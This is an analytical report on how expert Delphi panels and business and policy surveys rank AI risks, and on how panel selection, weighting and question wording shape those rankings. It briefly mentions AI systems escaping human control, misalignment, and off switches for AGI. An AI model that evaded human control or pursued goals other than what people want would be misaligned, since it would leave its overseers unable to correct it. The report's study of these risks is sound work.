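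The new order could come from new people answering, from the new question, or from panelists changing their minds. The third round had 43 usable answers and the second only 26, so at least 17 people in the third round had given no usable answer in the second. The researchers couldn't follow individuals from one round to the next because the university's ethics committee had required anonymous data.

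Even the winning option got only about twice as many votes as the average, and its supporters disagreed about who should do the testing, with suggestions that included "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". Stahl and colleagues had hoped for a consensus and concluded that "AI" may be too broad a concept for one. They also pointed out that the issues depend on each other. For example, the protection of personal data affects how far a system can discriminate.

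### Wanting a policy and expecting it

Ojanen and colleagues kept desirability and probability apart. They gave their panel statements about the future of AI policy and asked for two ratings of each, both from 1 to 5. These are some of the mean scores:

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust global governance of AI exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
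| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The experts wanted global governance and citizen participation most, but did not expect to get either. Combining the two ratings into a single priority score would have hidden this. For citizen participation, the average is about 3.5, which looks like lukewarm support for a policy the panel strongly favoured. A government choosing policies should look mainly at the first column, since its own choice will help to determine the second. The researchers suspect that talk of an AI race contributes to the gap between what people want and what they expect, because it makes them see the policies they prefer as a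 way of losing the race.

The panel gave less useful answers when it had to rank policies. Citizen participation ranked last of five aspects of AI governance, although several experts praised it in their comments. The mean ranks ranged only from 2.81 to 3.14, so the five aspects were nearly tied. Another question asked for ratings, but some experts used each number once, as if they were ranking, and the researchers had to exclude the results. The second round used only ratings because respondents had complained about ranking.

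The 19 experts in that round, held in May and June 2024, supported regulation much more firmly than Stahl and colleagues had found. Eighty per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry regulating itself. When the experts rated six ways to keep EU rules on AI up to date, they rated enough resources for enforcement highest, with a mean of 4.44. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new technology under supervision, were rated lowest, with a mean of 3.39.

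The two panels did not necessarily disagree. In 2020, experts rated possible laws alongside dozens of other measures, and a law scored lower if it was unlikely to be adopted. By 2024 the EU had its AI Act, and the question was how to make it work. The researchers acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents may also have increased support for regulation.

### Governing machines that do not exist yet

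The Millennium Project, an international futures-research organisation, ran a Delphi study on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems about as well as humans or better. The project first asked 55 leading experts 22 questions to collect the issues. It then recruited a broader panel that included lawyers, diplomats and ethicists, and reported the answers in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

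This second phase was a real-time Delphi, which has no separate rounds. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could return to the questionnaire as often as they liked, read other people's comments and edit their own. This format is faster, but people who answer on the first day and never return see far fewer of the arguments than people who answer on the last.

The size of the Millennium Project's panel depends on whether it includes people who signed in but answered nothing. The Millennium Project reported that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 gave at least one answer, but it also reported that 113 gave none, which would leave 225. Its *Future AI* (2026) refers to a survey of 335 people, which must include many who gave no answers. Recruitment was also loose, because the Millennium Project published an access code on its website alongside the invitation.

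The participants rated possible features of a UN agency that would certify how countries license civilian AGI systems. Seventy per cent gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the ability to switch off an AGI, both manually and automatically, if it breaks its operating rules. Fifty-seven per cent gave that score to compliance with a possible UN convention. Software inside the AGI that would let authorities audit it continuously came last of the seven features in this question, with 29 per cent. The summary still lists this software among its recommendations for developers but omits its score, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell that it had much less support than the off switch.

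Participants also judged how effective five models of global governance would be. The ratings were close, so they are better read as showing no favourite than as a ranking. The most popular model, a body of governments, companies and other groups working with narrow AI systems, was rated high or very high by 51 per cent. The least popular, a UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI, got 41 per cent. Two nearly opposite ideas fell in between: a decentralised AGI that nobody owns (45 per cent), and putting the most powerful chips into a few computing centres under international supervision (42 per cent).

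Several questions assumed there would be a UN agency, so the ratings are more useful for deciding how to design one than whether to have one. Ojanen and colleagues had their experts compare the UN system with four other forums for cooperation on AI. The UN system came last, with a mean of 2.79, and work on technical standards came first, with 3.63.

According to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the project's study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Jerome Glenn, who heads the project, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI.

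### What the panels have in common

Ojanen and colleagues say that most Delphi studies of AI concern its use in a single sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. They cite a forecast of AI's role in pathology and an assessment of its possible uses in making cars. Which risk to treat first is a different question, so the table covers only the four broader exercises.

| Exercise | Fieldwork | Panel and procedure | Main question | Leading answers |
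| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stahl and colleagues | October 2019 to October 2020 | Three-round Delphi with 41, 26 and 43 answers | Which ethical and human rights issues matter most, and which measures should come first? | Lack of transparency, lack of privacy, discrimination; testing methods as the first measure |
| The Millennium Project | November and December 2023 | Real-time Delphi with about 229 respondents | How should the world govern AGI? | An off switch; no clear favourite among governance models |
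| Ojanen and colleagues | April to June 2024 | Two-round policy Delphi with 22 and 19 answers from 29 people | Which risks to democracy are most prominent, and which policies are desirable and probable? | Concentration of power, disinformation, discrimination; resources for enforcement |
| United Nations | May 2024 | One survey with 348 respondents | Which harms will get substantially worse within 18 months? | Damage to information, use in armed conflict, inequality |

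Discrimination is the most consistent result. It was in the top five in all three exercises that ranked risks, although the panels answered different questions up to four and a half years apart. It was not in the top five in the 272-expert study, which ranked risks by severity.

Concentration of power and disinformation ranked higher in 2024 than in 2019. Concentration of power came first in the European study and, as part of inequality, third in the UN survey, after only five mentions in 2019. Disinformation had no category of its own among the 2019 answers, but came first or second in both 2024 exercises. The arrival of systems that write fluent text and the growth of a few very large AI companies may explain the change. The difference in method may also explain it, because the 2019 panel had to think of its own answers, while the 2024 panels found both risks on a prepared list, where experts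 may tick risks they would not have thought to write down. Asking a new panel the open question from 2019 would help to separate the two explanations.

Privacy, by contrast, fell from joint second in 2019 to joint sixth in the European study. The UN list had no separate item for privacy and mentioned mass surveillance only as an example of harmful use by states, so privacy's absence from the UN ranking doesn't show that experts had stopped worrying about it.

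Loss of control over AI systems is the risk whose ranking depends most on the question asked. The closest item to it in the 2019 answers, the "awakening" of AI, got two mentions, and autonomous actions came second to last in the UN survey. Several of the European experts wrote that near-term and medium-term harms to society worried them more than long-term threats to human existence. But misalignment scored high for catastrophe in the 272-expert study, which looked ahead to 2030. These views are compatible, since a danger may be unlikely to grow much in 18 months and still be among the worst that could happen within five years.

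## How do business and policy leaders rank AI among global risks?

Specialist panels mostly compare AI risks with one another, but governments and companies also have to weigh AI against risks such as war, inflation and floods. Several organisations survey leaders and risk managers about all of these risks together. AI ranked first in one recent survey, 17th in another, and 5th, 8th or 30th in a third, depending on the question.

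### The World Economic Forum's survey

The best-known ranking appears in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, has based the report on a survey of its network for two decades. For this edition, it received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025. After it removed duplicates, blank questionnaires and any completed in less than two minutes, 1,302 remained from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society.

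Respondents worked from a fixed list of 33 risks, each of which could harm a significant part of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. They chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the Forum counted the votes. The Forum also asked them to rate the likely impact of every risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and averaged the scores. Only 1,105 people rated at least one risk.

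| Entry on the list | Crisis in 2026 (share of votes) | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th (3%) | 6th | 8th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies, such as quantum computing | 30th (under 1%) | 33rd | 25th |

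Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against each other, ranked as the top risk for 2026 and over two years, while extreme weather ranked first over ten years.

AI ranked 8th as the likeliest source of a crisis in 2026 but 30th for severity over two years, even though the two-year period includes 2026, because the rankings were calculated differently. The first counts how many respondents chose each risk as the likeliest. Only 4 per cent of the 1,302 respondents, about 52 people, chose AI, but that was enough for 8th place because the risks below the leading few each received few votes. The second averages everyone's severity ratings, including those of the many respondents who see little danger from AI before 2028. Pollution ranked 9th for severity over two years but only 24th as the likeliest source of a crisis, because many people consider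 it fairly serious and hardly anyone puts it first.

### Why AI ranks so much higher over ten years

AI climbs 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, more than any other risk. A risk can climb simply because others fall, but the World Economic Forum reports that AI's average score also had one of the largest increases. (Biodiversity loss had the largest, although it climbed only 24 places.)

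The Forum suggests that respondents may see AI's harms as still fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Their outlook for technology gives some support to the first explanation, since 32 per cent expected it to be calm or stable over two years but only 18 per cent did over ten. In early 2024 the United Nations (2024) surveyed governments, companies, academics and civil society for its first Global Risk Report. Forty-two per cent of respondents expected AI and other frontier technologies to do significant harm to a large part of humanity in the next one to seven years, the highest share for any of 28 risks in that period. Someone who expects the harm in 2030 would give the same answer and still give AI a low score for the years to 2028.

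Executives in some countries expect the danger much sooner. The World Economic Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to identify the most severe threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in 20.

Overlap with other risks may well lower AI's two-year rank, but it can't by itself explain why AI ranks higher over ten years, because misinformation and cyber insecurity have their own entries on that list too. Overlap could explain the rise only if respondents expect AI to do different kinds of harm later on. The report's chapter on AI describes some candidates, including mass unemployment, a loss of purpose as human skills decline, and wars that escalate by mistake, but the report's editors developed these scenarios and did not take them from survey answers. Unemployment also has its own entry, which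 ranks 13th over two years and 14th over ten. This suggests that either few respondents expect AI to destroy jobs, or those who do count most of that harm under AI.

The severity ratings are harder to interpret because the Forum asked about "likely impact" without asking for a separate rating of likelihood. A respondent who thinks AI could do enormous damage but probably won't by 2028 could reasonably give it a 7 for the damage or a 2 because the damage is unlikely.

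### Risks to a company and risks to the world

Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) covers risks to business, while the Forum's survey covers harm to the whole world. In October and November 2025, 3,338 people from 97 countries and territories each chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks that mattered most to it. They included the insurer's customers, brokers and trade organisations, and its own underwriters and claims staff. Thirty-two per cent named AI, which ranked second to cyber incidents, named by 42 per cent.

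AI can cost a company a lot of money without doing much harm to the world. Allianz Commercial's examples of AI risks were implementation challenges, liability and misinformation. If a bank wastes its budget on an AI system that doesn't work, it suffers, but its competitors may gain its customers. Changes in legislation and regulation came fourth in the same ranking, and these could include a strict law on AI, even if it made everybody else safer. Biodiversity loss is the opposite case, because the extinction of a species rarely affects a company's accounts the following year. It came 17th among the business risks, with 4 per cent, but the Forum's respondents ranked it second over ten years.

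AI's second place reflects what companies expect more than what has happened to them. According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, few losses clearly involve AI so far, and AI would not yet rank among the main causes of loss in a list based only on insurance claims. Allianz thinks claims data probably understate the problem, because it is hard to prove that a criminal used AI to write a phishing email. That is plausible, though Allianz also sells insurance against such losses.

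For the insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions. According to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), 89 per cent of them work for AXA. Each expert ranked five of 20 risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. AI and big data came first, ahead of climate change, which still came first in a parallel survey of the public.

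AI ranked much lower in the UN survey of 1,111 respondents, which is separate from the UN's survey of 348 AI experts in the same year. Respondents rated each of the 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and on how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score, apparently by multiplying them, since the scores are too high to be sums. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2. AI and frontier technologies scored 31.0, which was 1.6 points below large-scale war in 10th place, so a small change in the ratings could have moved AI up several places.

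| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What they judged | AI's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations | February to May 2024 | 1,111 | Likelihood and severity of harm to humanity by 2050 | 17th of 28 |
| World Economic Forum | August and September 2025 | 1,302 | Likeliest cause of a global crisis in 2026 | 8th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | August and September 2025 | 1,105 | Global severity over two years | 30th of 33 |
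| World Economic Forum | August and September 2025 | 1,105 | Global severity over ten years | 5th of 33 |
| Allianz Commercial | October and November 2025 | 3,338 | Up to three main risks to an industry | 2nd of 20 |
| AXA | May and June 2026 | 4,345 | Impact on society over five to ten years | 1st of 20 |

The surveys in the table differ in more than whether they asked about risks to companies or to the world. Allianz Commercial's respondents could name three risks, while the Forum's could vote for one. The UN and AXA surveys were also two years apart, which is a long time in AI.

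### When the categories change

Comparing editions of the same survey is a safer way to find out whether concern about AI is growing. This works only if the organisers keep the same categories and the same kind of panel, but they often change one or the other.

| Entry | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Economic Forum: AI, current year | Outside the top 10 | 8th | Nothing |
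| World Economic Forum: AI, ten years | 6th | 5th | Nothing |
| World Economic Forum: misinformation, two years | 1st | 2nd | Nothing |
| World Economic Forum: misinformation, ten years | 5th | 4th | Nothing |
| World Economic Forum: cyber insecurity, current year | Outside the top 10 | 9th | Name, formerly "Cyber espionage and warfare" |
| Allianz Commercial: AI | 10th (10%) | 2nd (32%) | Name, formerly "New technologies" |
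| AXA: AI and big data | 4th | 1st | Panel and list of risks |

The two most striking results for AI, at Allianz Commercial and AXA, both come from comparisons across a break in the survey series. In the World Economic Forum's longer-horizon rankings, where the Forum did not change the entries for AI and misinformation, each moved by one place. AI also entered the top ten for the current year. That change is larger and involves no break, but it rests on 4 per cent of the votes.

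Some of the rise at Allianz Commercial probably reflects growing concern about AI. The old category, "New technologies", gave AI as its example, so people worried about AI could already choose it. But "Artificial intelligence" is easier to spot on a list, and the new version also mentions misinformation, which might have attracted people with a different worry. A new name doesn't guarantee a rise, since Allianz Commercial also changed "Shortage of skilled workforce" to "Talent or labor issues" that year, and that category slipped from 9 to 8 per cent. The comparison is weak, though, because that new name didn't contain a word that was in the news every day. To separate the effect of the name from the growth in concern, Allianz Commercial would have needed to show the old name to a random half of its respondents.

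The new name for the Forum's cyber entry covers criminals and faulty systems more obviously than "espionage and warfare" did. The Forum says it has kept the basic concept of each risk broadly the same over the years, but respondents see only the words on the list.

The break in AXA's survey series affects the whole ranking. Experts chose among 25 risks in 2025, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), and among 20 in 2026, including a new entry for social fragmentation. Removing minor risks can't by itself lift AI above the three risks that had outranked it, but it does free votes that may go to AI. The make-up of the panel also matters. European experts ranked geopolitical instability first in 2026, climate change second and AI third. If the new panel had a smaller share of Europeans, AI would have risen without anyone changing their mind. L'ADN advises caution about changes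 in rank for these reasons.

Splitting a subject into several entries can lower its rank even within one edition. In the Forum's vote on risks for 2026, AI got 4 per cent, misinformation 7 per cent and cyber insecurity 3 per cent. A single entry for all three would have had about 14 per cent, level with armed conflict in second place. The UN's list has a similar problem, because its definition of AI risks includes misinformation and inequality, which also have their own entries, ranked 3rd and 5th.

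### What the respondents know

Few respondents to these surveys are likely to specialise in AI. The Forum, unlike the 272-expert study, asked every respondent to rate every risk on the list, from government debt to infectious disease, and nobody is an expert on all of them. Most of AXA's experts know about risk in general and the kinds of loss an insurer sees.

These rankings are therefore better evidence of what worries decision-makers than of how dangerous AI is. The United Nations argues that perceptions influence which actions governments and institutions will support. A regulator who wants money for AI safety can benefit from knowing that many leaders consider the problem important but not urgent, which a panel that compares only AI risks can't show. But an organisation can't use a single entry called "AI" to decide which AI risk to treat first.

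AXA asked respondents who chose AI as a top risk for their reasons, and Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports the answers. Among the experts, 34 per cent pointed to human rights, bias and the misuse of data, and 28 per cent to jobs. The difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions came third. Discrimination, privacy and transparency also led the European ethics panel's answers in 2019, so the insurer's staff seem to worry about AI for fairly familiar reasons.

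### Does the news move the answers?

Recent events clearly affect some of the rankings. AXA's experts ranked climate change first in every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2020, when pandemics replaced it. Energy risks rose from 17th to 4th in AXA's ninth edition, in 2022, and The Brussels Times' *Global warming has become number one risk worldwide* linked the rise to geopolitical tensions. Atlas Magazine's *AXA releases 12th edition Future Risks Report* (2025) shows them 7th in 2024 and 8th in 2025. They returned to 5th in 2026, during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. The experts are supposed to look five to ten years ahead, and the outlook for the 2030s probably did not change that often.

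In Allianz Commercial's ranking for 2026, the share of respondents naming natural catastrophes fell from 29 to 21 per cent, which the company attributes partly to a quieter hurricane season. Yet insured losses from catastrophes reached $100 billion for the sixth year in a row. Part of the fall may be due to the survey's limit of three risks per person, since respondents had to drop something to make room for AI. But if the hurricane season did affect the answers, respondents were reacting more to the disasters they remembered than to total losses.

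The evidence that news coverage drives AI's ranking is mixed. AI jumped from 14th to 4th among AXA's experts in 2023, the first edition after the release of ChatGPT. Global Reinsurance (2023) reported that the share of experts who described the risk as emerging rapidly rose from 46 to 55 per cent in that edition. AI then stayed in fourth place for the next two editions, although it was almost constantly in the news. If coverage alone drove the ranking, AI should have kept rising, unless coverage of wars and elections offset the effect. AI moved by one place in a year in the Forum's ten-year ranking, which also suggests that long-term judgements can be fairly stable, although crime fell 14 places in that ranking over the same year.

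If respondents' answers clearly followed events, that could still be reasonable. ChatGPT was in the news, but it was also evidence of what AI systems could do, and an expert who learned from it should have changed their answer. Coverage distorts a ranking when it makes a risk more memorable without adding information about its size. These rankings can't be used to separate learning from distortion, because they don't show what respondents had read or whether the same people changed their answers.

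According to Infobae, AXA warns that tensions in the Middle East, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe may have influenced its 2026 results. The fieldwork ended on 24 June, just before the fires and droughts of July and August. If AXA had repeated the survey with the same experts in September, any rise in their ranking of climate change would have been better evidence that recent events influence the results than a comparison between editions.

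## Who counts as an expert, and how does the choice change the ranking?

A panel of specialists improves on the surveys of business leaders only if its organisers can identify specialists, and nobody licenses experts on AI risk. Mauksch, von der Gracht and Gordon (2020), in *Who is an expert for foresight?*, reviewed the methods researchers use to identify experts and asked which suit studies of the future. According to idw's *How experts become experts*, a press release about the review, it is often unclear how people came to be regarded as experts and what criteria organisers used to choose them.

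The right criteria for choosing experts depend on the panel's task. In *Die Expertenauswahl bei Delphi-Befragungen*, a German guide to choosing Delphi panels, Häder advises organisers to settle the study's aim before recruiting experts. Someone who knows a great deal about one obscure danger can help a panel identify hazards, but may be of little help in ranking 24 risks.

### Four tests of expertise

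| Test | Whom it admits | Whom it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | Researchers who have studied the subject in depth | Engineers, officials and investigators who rarely publish |
| Years in a relevant role | Practitioners who have seen systems fail | Newcomers, and people who know the harm but don't work on AI |
| Nomination by peers | People whom colleagues respect, including some the organisers had never heard of | People outside the nominators' circle |
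| Self-assessment | Anyone who believes they know the subject | Experts who underrate themselves |

Counting a researcher's publications is easier than judging their value. *Assessing scientific output through self-evaluation* (2026) compares the three publications that social scientists considered their best with their three most cited. Only 40 per cent of the chosen publications were also among the most cited. Citation counts also undervalue research of mainly local interest, so a panel recruited by citations may lack people who know how a risk affects a particular country.

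*A Latin American, Portuguese and Spanish consensus on a core communication curriculum*, a study of medical teaching, argues that nomination, in which experts name other experts, reduces the bias of a small committee picking people it already knows. But if the first people on the list all work on model safety, they will probably name colleagues who do too.

The choice of experts would matter little if the tests for expertise reliably picked out the people with the best judgement. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) checked whether they do, in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, the participants rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer factual questions in their field. They then answered five to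 ten such questions.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of their own expertise and their peers' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and more experienced people were rated higher. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. After the groups discussed the questions, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative number means that higher-status people made smaller errors. None of the correlations with error was statistically significant.

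The result is a good reason not to rely on the most eminent expert, but it doesn't show that status is worthless. Each workshop had at most 25 people, and in a group of 20 a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Five of the six correlations after discussion were in the expected direction.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar test with 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles (such as "Dr" or "Mr"), types of employer and how they joined the study made no clear difference to their accuracy. There was some evidence that the 54 who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, meaning their stated confidence better matched how often they were right. Requiring at least one publication may therefore be useful, but neither study supports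 requiring many.

Experience improves judgement most reliably when people quickly find out whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who find out within days. An expert who thinks that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 could work on the subject for years without such feedback.

### Who sat on the 272-expert panel?

Saeri and colleagues combined several of these tests, requiring panellists to have at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 panellists, 269 met the first condition, so the second let in only three more. The relevant roles were jobs in AI research labs, safety or governance organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks, or university posts focused on AI risk. Under these rules, a think-tank analyst with two years in the job could rate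 AI-assisted fraud, but a bank investigator with ten years' experience of fraud and none of AI governance could not.

Nobody checked the panellists' claims to know about particular risks. On average, they claimed to know about more than eight of the 24 risks, which may be realistic because many of the risks are related.

Not everyone answered the questions about where they were from and whom they worked for. Those who did gave these answers:

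| Region (211 answers) | Experts | Employer (227 answers) | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 91 | University | 102 |
| Europe | 76 | Other research organisation | 54 |
| Asia | 17 | Other company | 30 |
| Oceania | 15 | Other organisation | 20 |
| Middle East | 6 | Government | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | Frontier AI company | 9 |
| Africa | 2 | | |
| Other | 1 | | |

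Of the experts who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe. Another 61 people gave no region, so the share for the whole panel could be between 61 and 84 per cent.

Region can change the order of a ranking. In the UN's 2024 survey of AI experts, Western respondents put damage to information first, while everyone else put armed conflict first. The supplement to the 272-expert study doesn't break down severity scores by region, and a separate ranking from two or three people would mean little. Some risks may have had no experts from a region rating them. One panellist in eight claimed to know about environmental harm, so if the two African experts were typical, there is about a three in four chance that neither rated it.

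Staff at frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, may have seen what unreleased models can do, but their employers have a stake in the result. That stake could push their ratings in either direction, since a company might want regulators to consider its products safe, or might want them to impose rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In either case, the effect on the averages is small because only nine of the 227 people were frontier company staff. If all nine had rated a risk one point higher than everyone else, they would have raised its mean by about 0.04.

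The small number of panelists from frontier companies and governments may matter more for the responsibility ratings. The panel held the makers of general-purpose models and governance actors most responsible for dealing with the risks. Only 21 of the 227 panelists worked for frontier companies or governments, so most were assigning responsibility to others.

### Who answers, and who stays?

Saeri and colleagues recruited through four channels. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form on which anyone could volunteer, and approached professional networks. They could count invitations only for the first two. Of the 826 people they invited that way, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. That is low but normal for this kind of work. Stahl and colleagues got usable first-round answers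 from 18 per cent of the people they invited, and Ojanen and colleagues from 11 per cent.

The rest of the panel came through the open form or the networks. They made up 109 of the 272 (40 per cent) if "completed" refers to the first round, or 51 of the 214 who finished (24 per cent) if it refers to all three rounds.

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. *Who are Our Experts?* (Steinert and Ruggeri, 2020) used data on 414 people to compare respondents and non-respondents to an expert survey about trials after armed conflicts. People whose own research was closest to the subject were the most likely to respond, which should reassure organisers. Highly cited researchers and women were less likely to respond. The 272-expert panel was 68 per cent male, though Saeri and colleagues point out that some surveys of AI researchers have been 90 per cent male.

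People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. This changes the ranking only if their extra worry is greater for some risks than for others, and the same is true when specialists exaggerate the risks in their own field. For example, if people who fear misaligned AI are especially keen to respond, while people who fear biased hiring software are too busy, misalignment will rank higher and discrimination lower. A regulator should therefore worry less about whether the panel is too pessimistic overall than about whether it over-represents people worried about particular risks.

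Rewards can also affect who takes part. Many of the panellists are among the paper's 188 authors. If the researchers offered authorship from the start, it probably appealed more to academics than to civil servants, who may need permission to put their names on a paper.

The 272-expert study kept 79 per cent of its panel to the end, close to the 80 per cent that *The process of replication target selection in psychology* gives as typical for Delphi studies. Losing a fifth of the panel does little harm if those who leave resemble those who stay, but it does more if they leave because they disagree. If 15 of 20 experts rate a risk 4 and the other five rate it 1, the mean is 3.25. If three of those five then drop out, the mean rises to 3.65 and the panel looks more united, although nobody has changed their mind.

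Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the 12 people who returned for their second round and the seven who were new. With groups that small, only a very large difference would have been visible.

### How much should each group count?

An average gives every panellist the same weight, so the largest group has the most influence. If group A made up 79 per cent of a hypothetical panel and group B 21 per cent, group A's ratings would carry 79 per cent of the weight in the average.

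| | Risk X | Risk Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rating in group A (79%) | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Mean rating in group B (21%) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean of all panellists | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Mean with equal weight for each group | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The panel's mean for risk X is 0.79 × 3.6 + 0.21 × 2.8, or 3.432. For risk Y, it is 0.79 × 3.3 + 0.21 × 3.9, or 3.426. X is barely ahead, and only while group A makes up more than 78.6 per cent of the panel. On a panel of 211 people, replacing two typical members of group A with two typical members of group B would put Y first. If the two groups count equally, Y leads by 3.6 to 3.2.

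Neither set of weights is correct in itself. If the groups disagree about facts, the better-informed group should count for more, but organisers seldom know which group that is. If they disagree because Y does more damage where group B lives, choosing the weights means deciding whose harm matters more, which is a political decision. An organisation that acts for the whole world would have trouble defending a ranking if that decision depended on who happened to be recruited.

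Saeri and colleagues suggest weighting as a future improvement, but it can't make up for missing people. If the seven named regions in their study counted equally, each of the two African experts would have about 45 times the influence of each North American, and those two people would represent the whole continent. Recruiting more people from the missing regions would be better. Where that fails, organisers can publish each large group's scores beside the overall mean, so readers can see whether the order depends on the weights.

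### How large and how mixed should a panel be?

Delphi panels have ranged from four people to several thousand, but most have between 8 and 20, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. In a panel of ten, one member with unusual views can move a risk several places in the ranking. Larger panels produce more stable rankings but take more work to manage.

The claim that 23 experts are enough for stable answers comes from Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*. They took the first-round answers of 23 specialists in healthcare quality and simulated larger panels by repeatedly sampling those answers. This method can show how much the result varies by chance. Because the 23 had similar training and the simulated panellists were copies of them, it can't show what a person with a different background would have said.

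Evidence from medicine suggests that a panel's makeup affects its ratings. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, a systematic review, cites studies in which ratings differed between specialties and between mixed and single-specialty panels. Speech therapists and British experts predominated on the panel for *CATALISE*, a Delphi study on language problems in children. The researchers concede that a panel with more teachers, doctors or parents might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

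The review recommends mixed panels, partly because psychological research suggests that varied groups may make better decisions. But *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* warns that people with different backgrounds find it harder to agree. An organiser who has promised a consensus therefore has a reason to recruit people who think alike. This difficulty also makes high agreement more impressive when it comes from a varied panel.

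### Specialists or generalists?

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Research on grant applications gives this view some support. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) compared reviewers' assessments with what the funded projects later achieved, and found that reviewers' ability to predict success depended on their expertise in the field.

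But grant reviewers judge one proposal at a time, while ranking risks requires comparisons across fields, and specialists may be no better at those than generalists. Each risk in the 272-expert study had a different set of judges, so an especially worried set could have pushed a risk up the list. The top five risks were so close that even small differences between the sets of judges could have changed their order.

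The public data allow a partial check. Most panellists probably rated several risks, so an analyst can subtract each person's average score from their ratings and rank the risks by the adjusted ratings. This removes the effect of people who rate everything high, but not of those who exaggerate only the risk they work on.

Organisers could also divide the work by having specialists score the risks in their own fields and write down their reasons. The whole panel would then read those reasons and rank the full list. Generalists would be useful at that stage because they have no field of their own to defend. This would add another round and a lot of reading, which would probably make more people drop out.

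## Do experts from different disciplines rank AI risks differently?

Mixing disciplines on a panel changes the ranking only if the disciplines disagree about the risks. Panels on AI risk draw mainly on five groups: machine-learning researchers, who build the systems; AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems under human control; ethicists and lawyers, who deal with fairness, rights and accountability; social scientists, who deal with the effects on work and politics; and security specialists, who deal with attacks. Many people belong to more than one group.

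Survey evidence partly supports the common stereotype that safety researchers fear extinction while ethicists fear discrimination. Safety researchers disagree much more strongly than other AI researchers with the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. The evidence that ethicists fear discrimination is weaker, because the panels of ethicists and lawyers answered different questions.

### What each field puts first

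The most detailed ratings from machine-learning researchers come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These five had the highest shares of "substantial" and "extreme" answers:

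- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 86 per cent
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 79 per cent
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73 per cent
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73 per cent
- AI making economic inequality worse, 71 per cent

None of the five scenarios requires an AI system to escape human control. But when the same population was asked about that danger directly, 54 per cent of respondents called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an advanced system to do what people want and not merely what they ask for, very important or among the most important problems in the field. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario may get a high concern rating because respondents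 think it would be disastrous, because they think it is likely, or both.

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers about their values and visions of the future. The team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in 2025. Team member Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that over 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" They worked in industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries. According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3 per cent named existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparable disasters.

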